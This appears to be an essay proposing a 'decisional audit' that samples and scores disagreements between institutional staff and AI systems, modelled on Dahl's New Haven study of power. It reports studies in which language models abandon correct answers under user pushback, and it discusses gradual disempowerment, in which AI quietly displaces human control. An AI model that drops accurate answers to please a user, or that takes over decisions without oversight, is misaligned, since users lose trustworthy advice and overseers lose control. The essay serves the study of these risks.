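# Sampling and Scoring Human–AI Disagreements to Audit Who Prevails in Institutions

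## The question of who prevails, and the New Haven precedent

A decisional audit is a proposed way of finding out who prevails when people and AI systems inside an institution favour different outcomes. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office reviews a claim for housing support and concludes that the applicant should have the money, but the office's AI system, working from the same file, marks the claim for refusal. The caseworker might grant the claim anyway, or might let the refusal stand because there are thirty more files to clear that day. One such case would reveal little about the office, so the audit would cover the whole run of disagreements to measure how often the institution adopts each side's position and whether the pattern changes when more is at stake.

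The caseworker here is the human principal, meaning the person or body that has authority over the decision and that the AI system is supposed to work for. The refusal is the AI position, meaning the option that the system recommends, ranks first or acts to bring about. The term does not imply that the system wants anything. The caseworker may have misread the rules, and the refusal may have been correct, but an auditor would leave aside who was right because the audit is about influence, which people can use badly.

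### Why count at all

The worry behind the question is called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power, and without AI systems coordinating to seek it. Institutions serve people tolerably well, it says, because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people as workers and taxpayers. Both influences weaken as AI takes over more of the labour and the thinking. A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so its managers have a defensible reason to hand a little more over to AI each year. The pressures also spread, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping politics and public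 opinion.

They envisage an extreme end point, a permanent loss of influence for humanity and possibly extinction. They argue from incentives and do not measure how far any particular office or ministry has already moved in that direction. Someone who doubts the end point may still want to know about the early stages, which are the part an audit could observe.

In the benefits office, the shift might begin when staff fall behind and the office lets the system sort incoming claims. Sorting goes well, so the office has the system draft the letters too. A year later, refusals go out automatically unless a caseworker objects within a day. Each step had a sound reason, but nobody decided that the system should settle who gets housing support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that individually reasonable transfers of authority can together weaken the institutions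 through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, says in the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that thousands or millions of sensible delegations can add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

People can lose influence when they delegate, but they often keep the means to change the rules or take the authority back, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. The amount of delegation is therefore a poor guide to how much influence people have lost. So are measures of how much an institution uses AI, which are the easiest figures to collect. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would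 simply be glad of the help.

Two benefits offices that run every file through the same system would have identical usage figures, even if caseworkers in one use it to find missing documents and then decide as they see fit, while those in the other sign whatever it produces. Kulveit and colleagues' list of research priorities, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises it, starts with this problem of telling AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. General prosperity would not reveal the difference either. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that thrives on every ordinary measure while people's share in directing it shrinks.

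*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. It also found users treating the assistant as an authority figure, and a rise over time in the potential for disempowerment in user feedback data, though it could not determine the cause of the rise. These findings are useful and somewhat worrying, but they concern people running their own lives. Someone who asks for a script and follows it may never have held a different view, so there may have been no disagreement for either side to win. Conversations with an assistant also don't show what an institution went on to do.

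### How Dahl studied New Haven

In the 1950s, political scientists and sociologists faced a similar puzzle about who prevails when people disagree with each other. New Haven, Connecticut, had honest elections and a broad franchise, but also enormous inequality. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the city's real property by assessed value. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked who actually ran such a city.

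The sociologist Floyd Hunter had already studied power in Atlanta by asking local professionals, and the supposedly powerful themselves, to name the most powerful people in the city. He concluded that a fairly small set of corporate leaders held power there. Critics called his approach the reputational method. Another sociologist, C. Wright Mills, had studied power at the national level by tracing the social and economic connections of the people in top posts, an approach now known as the positional method. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, G. William Domhoff, a sociologist in the tradition of Hunter and Mills and a persistent critic of Dahl, matches each approach with a question. He pairs the positional method with "who sits?", the reputational method with "who stands out?", and the method Dahl preferred with "who wins?"

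Dahl made two objections to the older approaches in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). The first was that neither Hunter nor Mills had seriously examined an array of specific cases to test his main hypothesis. The second was that the hypothesis of a ruling elite could be defended against any evidence. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to form an elite, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders don't form one either, the believer can say that others are hidden behind those, and so on without end.

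Both objections apply fairly well to AI. A count of the departments that use an AI system is a positional measure, since it shows the system's place in the institution. A staff survey on whether "the algorithm really runs this place" is a reputational measure. Either may be informative, but a claim that AI governs an institution from behind its human officials can become as hard to refute as the claim about hidden bankers, unless someone specifies which decisions would count against it.

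Dahl's alternative was the decisional method, which studies power by reconstructing particular decisions and seeing whose preferences won. The study covered three issue areas: party nominations for office, public education and urban redevelopment. In education, Dahl picked out eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, including an eye-testing programme, new procedures for promoting teachers and proposals to spend more on school libraries. The evidence came largely from interviews, including fifty with prominent citizens who had taken an active part in decisions. For each area, Dahl asked who had successfully initiated or vetoed proposals. (The political scientist David Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that this was only one of six working measures of influence in the book, though it is the one critics focused on.) Dahl could then compare the names across the three areas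 and check them against lists of the city's business leaders and high society.

In each area a few people had most of the direct influence, and they were mostly different people from one area to the next. The mayor, Richard C. Lee, was the nearest to an exception, playing a leading part in both redevelopment and the schools. The business leaders, whom Dahl called the Economic Notables, could sometimes block what they disliked, but Dahl judged them one influential group among many. "An elite no longer rules New Haven", Dahl wrote, adding that the people did not rule in any strict democratic sense either. Different people had come to hold wealth, popularity, public office and social standing, so an advantage in one did not bring an advantage in all. Dahl called this a system of dispersed inequalities, and his conclusion is usually labeled pluralist.

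In the redevelopment case, notables of one kind or another appeared among the participants 27 times as often as chance would predict, many of them as members of an official advisory committee. Dahl gave this little weight, although it would look like control if power were judged by position. He discounted it partly because notables were still only a tenth of the participants, and partly because there was evidence that the committee was passive and did what the mayor wanted. When an institution that uses AI requires a human signature on every refusal, its staff are in a similar position to the committee members, and no one can tell from the signatures alone whether the staff ever change an outcome.

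The decisional method seems able to find a dominant group where there is one. A decisional audit would have a serious problem if the method could find only dispersed power. Domhoff reports that later studies of Atlanta, which used the decisional method alongside the reputational one, supported Hunter's findings, and that in a study of Dallas all three methods led to the same conclusion.

Whether it does so depends on which decisions the researcher examines and what evidence of them the researcher sees, and Dahl's critics attacked the New Haven study on both counts. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a restudy of the city, Domhoff complains that Dahl chose the three issue areas arbitrarily and relied too much on interviews with the mayor and the mayor's aides, without the written records. The first complaint is about issue selection bias, which arises when the chosen issues favour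 one answer about who has power. The second is about visibility bias, which arises when a researcher counts recorded or public influence and misses the rest. Baldwin thinks the long quarrel over Dahl's book was mostly about methods and measures of this sort, and had little to do with the concept of power itself. If so, the quarrel is a good source of mistakes to avoid.

### The proposed audit

Dahl could spend several years studying a few dozen decisions in New Haven and talk to the people who had made them. A benefits agency or a hospital may use AI in thousands of decisions a week, most of them small. An auditor can't reconstruct them all and has to sample. The auditor also has to take the AI's position from the system's output, because there is no equivalent of asking a participant what they wanted. The audit would have five steps.

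1. **Define a disagreement.** A decision counts only if the human principal's position and the AI position formed independently of each other and the institution cannot adopt both. A caseworker who had no view until the system supplied one has not disagreed with it.
2. **Draw decisions.** The auditor takes them from a sampling frame, which is the list or procedure that supplies the cases, so that nobody picks a decision because it was famous or easy to study.
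3. **Find hidden cases.** Some disagreements are latent: they would appear if somebody elicited both positions, but nobody voiced or recorded them. The caseworker who would have granted a claim but never opened the file belongs here.
4. **Score outcomes.** For each disagreement the auditor establishes whose position the institution adopted. The share that went the human principal's way is the human win rate.
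5. **Weight by stakes.** Each decision carries a stakes weight, a number that the auditor fixes before scoring the outcome, so that waiving a late fee does not count for as much as stopping an eviction.

This audit is a proposal whose parts have precedents, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a full version that samples an institution's disagreements with its AI systems, weights them and scores who won. Related research is also young. In April, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how human decision-making erodes. They offered a mathematical model of group decisions and recommended that researchers develop "agency evaluations", because existing tests of AI cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not how a system affects the structure of human decision-making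 around it.

In the interview of 10 June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND is "working now to develop what we call agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux also named some trends worth measuring: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. Boudreaux did not describe a procedure for sampling or scoring decisions in the interview, so it is hard to tell how closely the finished audits will resemble Dahl's method.

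From that description, RAND's audit would start with a new model and assess how it might affect human decision-making, whereas a decisional audit starts with an institution and examines decisions it has already made. The two could still be useful to each other, since an auditor could later check a forecast that a model will weaken human influence in claims offices by examining decisions in one. They overlap in the first of Boudreaux's trends. Overrides are easy to count wherever a system keeps logs, but an override rate is a share of all recommendations, including the many that the caseworker would have agreed with anyway.

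## What counts as a disagreement between a person and an AI system

To leave those agreements out of the count, an auditor needs a rule for recognising a disagreement. The audit's first step defines one by four conditions: the positions concern the same decision, come from a shared set of options, and are incompatible, and neither side had access to the other's position while forming its own.

### The four conditions

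Judging whether a breast lump looks suspicious and choosing whether to take a biopsy are separate decisions, and a person may agree with an AI system on one but not the other. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to do both for 15 invented cases, each described in writing and accompanied by an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the case was malignant and the estimate was right, residents in their first three years chose the right risk category only 44% of the time but the right plan 92% of the time. An auditor would therefore find a conflict in more than half of these cases if they compared the AI estimate with the category, but in fewer than one in ten if they compared it with the plan. Defining the decision by what the institution will do, such as booking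 the biopsy or paying the claim, is safer.

Both sides also need the same options. In a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used a customised version of GPT-4 that listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, although the form asked the physicians for three of each. To score the system alone, the researchers took its first three next steps as its answer, even though nobody had told it to rank them. That was reasonable for marking a test, but an auditor who did the same would be partly inventing the AI position. In the benefits office, a caseworker may be able to grant a claim, refuse it or ask for more papers, while the system can only output "grant" or "refuse". The caseworker would then appear to oppose the system on every incomplete file. (A system that removes options before the caseworker sees them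 raises the separate problem of agenda control.)

The two positions must also be incompatible, which is easier to check. If the caseworker wants to grant a claim and the system recommends a review in six months, the office can do both. Without this condition, such cases would count as human wins even though neither side lost. For sums of money, the auditor should set a tolerance beforehand so that a difference of two pounds doesn't count as a disagreement.

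Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Someone who reads an AI's recommendation to refuse and then decides to refuse might have reached the same view alone. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers saw the AI recommendation only after making a first choice, because when the two match, only the order can show whether the advice influenced the choice. Offices rarely work in that order. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a Catalan system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment before they confirm or modify it, so they never state an independent judgment. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time. That figure could mean that they share its view of nearly every prisoner, or that they held other views they would have recorded if anyone had asked.

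### Whose position is it?

In a benefits office, the human side of a disagreement could be the caseworker, the manager, the ministry, or the claimants and taxpayers whom the decision affects. The human side is whoever has authority over the particular decision, so it can change from file to file. It is the caseworker where the rules leave room for judgment, and the manager where grants above a certain sum need a manager's approval. Affected people count as principals only where they hold that authority themselves, as patients do when they consent to surgery. An auditor who always treated the caseworker as the human side would record some cases in which the ministry prevailed over its own staff as victories for AI. Treating the public as the human side would mean guessing what the public wants.

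A person's position is narrower than their values. *Who's in Charge?* considers whether a value judgment is authentic, meaning true to the deeper principles that guide someone across situations. It mostly measures the potential for distortion instead, because conversations seldom reveal what a user values. An audit would face the same problem, but it can use what the principal would have decided on the file before seeing any output.

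An AI system's recommendation is already a position that a person can disagree with, but a score becomes one only when somebody adds a threshold. A fraud score of 0.62 means refusal if the threshold is 0.6 and nothing if it is 0.7. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system acting as first reader matched human readers at catching cancers. But at the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, it raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human first reader. A different threshold would have changed the system's position on some of the same women.

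In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) touch on who was responsible for the threshold in Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. If so, an operator who objected to a target may have been disagreeing with the commanders at least as much as with the software.

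The benefits office can sort such cases by re-scoring the file at other plausible thresholds. If the claim fails at all of them, the refusal comes from the score and is the AI position. If it fails only at the cut-off that the ministry deliberately chose, the caseworker disagrees with the ministry, and the file is not counted. If the refusal depends on a vendor's default that nobody in the ministry examined, it is an AI position, with the vendor noted as its source, because a vendor has no authority over housing claims. Ministries will sometimes have approved a default without much thought, and an auditor will need a rule for classifying those cases before seeing who won.

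Some systems act without recommending anything first. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, while the agents form their own sub-goals and plans. This suggests attributing the goals people set to them, and the sub-goals and plans to the agent. If a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog and it closes forty claims because each lacks a signature, clearing the backlog is the manager's position and closing those claims is the AI position. The auditor then has to get a human position on the closures from someone who doesn't yet know what the agent did.

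Two officials may cite conflicting AI advice on the same claim, one from the office's own software, which recommends refusing it, and the other from a chatbot, which recommends granting it. The experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives participants a similar conflict, between a company's AI and a personal one. The auditor should find out which official has authority over the claim and what that official would have decided without either system, then compare that position with each AI position separately. If there are only two options, an official who already had a view must disagree with exactly one of the systems. If the official had no view before reading the advice, one system's output prevailed over the other's, and the file should not count toward the human win rate.

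### Answers that change from run to run

A language model may give different answers to the same input because it usually picks its words partly at random. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments by sending each the same requests repeatedly. None reproduced its output on every prompt, and 12 changed at least one assessment label. On one item about glucose meters, two runs cited the same document but gave opposite labels, and three more answered that they could not determine the matter.

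Models seem more consistent on plain clinical choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each case to each of 12 models ten times and measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly between two options. Eleven models had a median entropy of 0. The median for a panel of physicians was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. The people in an institution may therefore vary more than its software, although the physician figure reflects variation between physicians, not within one. Models' answers are less uniform on graded scales. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) measures modal-response frequency, the share of runs that give the most common answer. On five- and seven-point scales, its median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

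Suppose a system would refuse a claim in 70% of runs and grant it in 30%. Recording only the majority answer would be wrong because it miscounts disagreements. If the caseworker would grant 100 such claims, the majority rule gives 100 disagreements, but an office that ran the system once per claim would have seen about 70. Where the office received an independent output, the auditor should record that output as the AI position and report the 70% beside it as a measure of stability. Where the auditor has to reconstruct the AI position afterwards, the claim should count as 0.7 of a disagreement. The auditor can then report the human win rate with and without the claims that had unstable outputs, using a cut-off for instability fixed in advance.

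The number of runs also matters. If a system refuses in seven of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate is about 40% to 89%. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that even after 21 identical answers, a different answer could still have a probability of up to 13%.

### Does software need preferences?

Dahl wanted to know whose preferences prevailed, and one objection to asking this about AI systems is that software has no preferences. On this view, the benefits system doesn't want to refuse the claim, and saying that it prevailed hides the people who did, such as the vendor or the official who bought the system.

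The audit needs only a position that is stable and attributable. A position is stable if the same file tends to produce the same output, and attributable if the auditor can trace the output to a particular system with particular settings. Stability matters because if an office settled claims by tossing a coin, the result would often overrule its caseworkers, and they would lose influence, but the decisions would follow no consistent pattern. A system that reliably refuses claimants with irregular incomes does produce such a pattern, and claimants would notice if the office stopped using it.

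There is decent evidence of such patterns. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models showed stable dispositions, including an aversion to tedious work, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models rarely made circular choices, and their estimated attitudes to risk varied by nearly a factor of four between model families. Two agencies that buy different models could therefore end up with different levels of caution that nobody in either agency chose.

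None of this shows that a model wants anything. The objection doesn't prevent auditors from counting disagreements, but it still has some force when they interpret the result, because a high rate of AI wins may reflect a vendor's influence. That is a good reason to record where each AI position came from.

### People who change their minds

Suppose a caseworker writes "grant", then reads the system's refusal and its reasons, and signs the refusal. This counts as a disagreement because the caseworker and the system reached incompatible decisions before either had access to the other's. Whether the caseworker was persuaded or merely deferred is a separate question about power. If the system's reasons included a fact the caseworker had missed, the auditor should record that too, because the caseworker's first judgment was based on less information.

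For numerical judgments, researchers measure such movement by the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice, and F is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 20, sees advice of 40 and finishes at 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and in a yes-or-no decision it can only be 0 or 1.

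Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's first estimate, and more under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment in about 7% of consultations.

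Advice can have a larger effect when people see it before making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the last case. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI assessment reached the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. The system was right about the other two cases, and 63.2% of those who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Helpful advice is as much of a problem for an audit as harmful advice, because either can remove a disagreement before anyone records it.

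Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers. With false AI findings on screen, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment, misleading estimates cut junior residents' accuracy on treatment plans from 77.3% to 45.3% but barely affected senior residents.

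Senior staff may not hold their own view when the advice is in front of them. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that designs that led with a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence participants required before deciding, even where overall performance stayed the same. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

### Systems that give way

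An AI system's view can also lose its independence when the system has access to the human's. In a study by Everett and colleagues, one group of physicians consulted the AI from the start, and the other pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. The system was instructed to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, that analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the system had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

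Newer models still change their answers under pushback, though by very different amounts. Huang and Zhang tested eleven of them with about 760,000 replayed exchanges. Each replay contained a question, an answer already given and one line of pushback from a user, and a matched control omitted only that line. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its answer by 38.1 percentage points but did not change Claude Opus 5's. A mild challenge that stated no opposing view raised the rate by only 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini but by 21.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where they all agreed. A caseworker's passing comment is therefore also most likely to change the output on the 70/30 file.

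*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models working as agents also yield to users, changing 4–11% of answers after a bare "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt telling the model to prioritise accuracy lowered sycophancy in all eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

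A model that changes its answer when challenged is sometimes correcting a mistake rather than giving in. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) separates the cave rate k, at which right answers become wrong under challenge, from the correction rate c, at which wrong answers become right. If a model starts with accuracy a, a challenge corrects a share (1 − a)c of all its answers and makes a share ak wrong, so accuracy rises whenever a is below c/(c + k). With c at 30% and k at 10%, a challenge helps if the model's initial accuracy is below 75%. Letting the model write a full reply before its final answer raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points. Huang and Zhang saw both patterns on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the sum and corrected itself, while Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user asserted the opposite.

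The audit defines the AI's position as the answer the system gave, or would have given, before it had access to the human's view. If the system later abandons that answer, the audit counts the change as part of the outcome, whether or not the new answer is better. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes an unusual case in which a model's written reasoning stays correct throughout a conversation while its stated answer changes under pressure. Here too, the audit records the first stated answer, because officials act on stated answers.

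An office that records only final positions will miss human wins where the system changed its answer and AI wins where the system's advice changed the person's mind. These errors skew the count in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Three ways to obtain independent positions

The most direct procedure is to record the human judgment first.

1. The office hides the AI output everywhere it might appear, including in labels and the order of the queue.
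2. The official reads the file and chooses from the agreed options, one of which is "no view yet".
3. The software locks that entry.
4. The official then sees the output and makes the final decision.

Hiding the output can be difficult. During the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the system's "normal" tag was already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists used it to choose which viewing software to open. The "no view yet" option is for people who would otherwise invent a position. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, and raising the stakes made no clear difference.

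Committing to a judgment may also change what people do next. Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft, then offered them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers at a rate of 0.065, compared with 0.116 in a similar group of the public. Both rates are low, perhaps partly because everyone had already given an answer. But Agudo and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, people who judged first were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't (43.2% against 34.2%). Since the evidence conflicts, an office should have people judge first on a random share of its files and compare the final decisions with those on the rest.

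A second procedure leaves the original official alone and asks somebody else.

1. The auditor takes a decided file and removes the AI output, the decision and any notes that reveal either.
2. An official with the same training and authority decides it without AI.
3. The auditor compares that decision with the AI position.
4. Some files go to several officials, to show how much they differ among themselves.

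This borrows from the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge separately and a second unaided person breaks ties. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this method with over 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets. The first person and the AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people shown correct advice that contradicted their own first judgment adopted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people shown wrong advice that contradicted their own first judgment.

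A second person is therefore a poor substitute for a particular colleague who has already taken a side. The procedure estimates how the office would decide without AI, so it works better for totals than for individual files. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) made the same comparison in the field by randomising whether a judge received algorithmic risk recommendations, and found that providing them did not change the judge's error rate.

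The remaining procedure re-runs the system without the human's comments.

1. The auditor retrieves the original input, instructions, settings and model version.
2. The auditor deletes the official's opinions but keeps any facts the official supplied. "I'd grant this" goes, and "the lease ended in May" stays.
3. The system processes the edited file many times, in a fresh session each time.
4. The auditor records the share of runs that favour each option.
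5. The auditor repeats the runs with the comments restored, to see how much they moved the output.

Everett and colleagues' result shows why the auditor must delete the comments rather than tell the system to ignore them. Many comments mix fact with opinion ("she's obviously about to be evicted"), so two people should edit a sample separately and compare results. The procedure also requires the old model, which the vendor may have retired, so an office that expects an audit would do better to run the comment-free version while the claim is still open and store the answer where the caseworker can't see it.

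## Why override rates do not show who prevails

Few offices store answers of this kind. Most keep only a log of the system's recommendations and officials' final decisions, which is enough to calculate the override rate. If caseworkers rejected or changed 50 of the benefits system's last 1,000 recommendations, the rate was 5%. An office where caseworkers win every disagreement with the system could produce the same rate, so the figure doesn't show that staff approve whatever the system recommends.

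### Two unknowns and one number

Suppose the system made N recommendations, the caseworkers disagreed with D of them, and the office adopted the caseworker's position in W of those disagreements. If every override is a disagreement that the caseworker won, and every such win appears in the log as an override, then there were W overrides, and:

W / N = (D / N) × (W / D)

The override rate equals the share of decisions with a disagreement multiplied by the human win rate. An auditor can calculate the product from the log, but neither factor. Every row below has an override rate of 5% over 1,000 files.

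| Disagreements | Caseworker's position adopted | AI position adopted | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 250 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% |

In the top row, the caseworkers disagree with the system on 5% of files and never give way. In the bottom row, they disagree on half the files and prevail in one in ten of those disagreements, so 450 claimants get an outcome that their caseworker would not have chosen.

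The share of decisions with a disagreement must be at least as high as the override rate, because the human win rate can't exceed 100%. If the override rate is 5%, people disagreed with the system on at least 5% of decisions, but the rate sets no upper limit. The human win rate must also be at least 5%, because the share of decisions with a disagreement can't exceed 100% either, but that is only a weak guarantee. Low override rates, the ones that worry people, are the least informative because the bounds tighten as the rate rises. At an override rate of 80%, people must be winning at least four in five disagreements.

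The identity needs adjusting in two situations. A caseworker may change a recommendation because a payslip arrived after the system had processed the file, which is an override without a disagreement. A system may also change its recommendation after the caseworker comments, as chatbots often do, and the log then records agreement even though the caseworker prevailed. An auditor has to count both kinds of case separately before using the formula.

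### Risk scores in Spain

The best-known override figure in policing comes from VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry has used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software weights the answers and assigns a risk level, and each level brings compulsory protection measures. The software uses a fixed formula and does not learn from data, but the officer, like the caseworker, can accept its output or change it.

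In a reported 95% of cases, officers keep the risk level that VioGén assigns automatically. This figure doesn't show whether they defer to the system, because it doesn't show what level they would have chosen unaided. If they would have chosen the same level in those cases, they have delegated nothing. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the Spanish algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas carried out without access to the ministry's data, nevertheless concludes from the figure that officers are "delegating their agency" to the system.

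The figure is also old. Eticas took it from a study published in 2014, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* dates the finding to the same year. In July 2026, the legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal cited Eticas in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* when writing that police change about 5% of scores. By then, the protocol had been revised at least twice since the study, in 2019 and 2025. Spanish officials gave an acceptance rate of about 95% more recently than the 2014 study, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the old figure.

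Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol in force since 30 June 2025, officers see the automatic level and may raise it if they notice signs of danger that the questionnaire doesn't capture, but they may not lower it. An officer who thinks a level is too high has no authority to change it, so the ministry is the human principal for that choice and an auditor would exclude the case. Such cases still count in the denominator of the override rate. If officers wanted a higher level in 6% of cases and raised it in 5%, they would have prevailed in five out of six disagreements where they had the authority to do so, and the acceptance rate would still be 95%.

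The 2025 protocol also abolished the lowest of the five risk levels, which had contained 45% of active cases in 2021 according to Eticas. An officer who would once have raised a woman from that level to "low" no longer needs to override the software, so the override rate could fall without officers deferring more. Another new protocol may again make rates hard to compare over time. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry is preparing it after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce it. If its new risk factors include signs that officers now add by hand, overrides will become rarer because the software has improved.

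In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk, as The New York Times found and The Star reported. An officer who accepted one of those scores may have agreed with it, or may have had doubts and let it stand. The second case would be a disagreement in which the AI's position prevailed. It matters which happened because the two cases need different remedies, and the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between them.

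The same question applies to RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison tool, which has a reported disagreement rate of 3.2%. An older account, AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, also says that professionals' evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials are stricter when judging on their own, they presumably disagree with the tool fairly often, and the 3.2% rate would mean that they frequently let a more lenient score stand. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small number of prisoners could account for the difference in average strictness.

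### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Clinical alerts provide evidence closer to what an audit needs, because the clinician has usually entered a decision before the alert appears. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the medical record as the clinician types and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before changing or keeping the decision. A red alert about a prescription is therefore close to an explicit disagreement, although the AI position is not independent because the tool reads the clinician's entry first. A red alert about a missing blood pressure reading may not reflect a disagreement, because the clinician may simply have forgotten it.

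*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, with no significant difference after adjustment. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate among these alerts is 23.2% if it counts only outright rejection, and 80.5% if it also counts advice followed only in part.

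The panel rated 91.8% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged that clinicians had no clinical justification for 71.6% of their choices about whether to follow them. Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice (65%) must have been unjustified too. The clinicians kept at least part of their own plan most of the time, so they had influence, but it would be hard to describe that influence as careful control.

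Because the panel sampled only red alerts, its figures cannot show how often clinicians and the tool disagreed across all visits. An earlier study at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), provides an approximate denominator. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in a "shadow mode" that logged the alerts it would have shown. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

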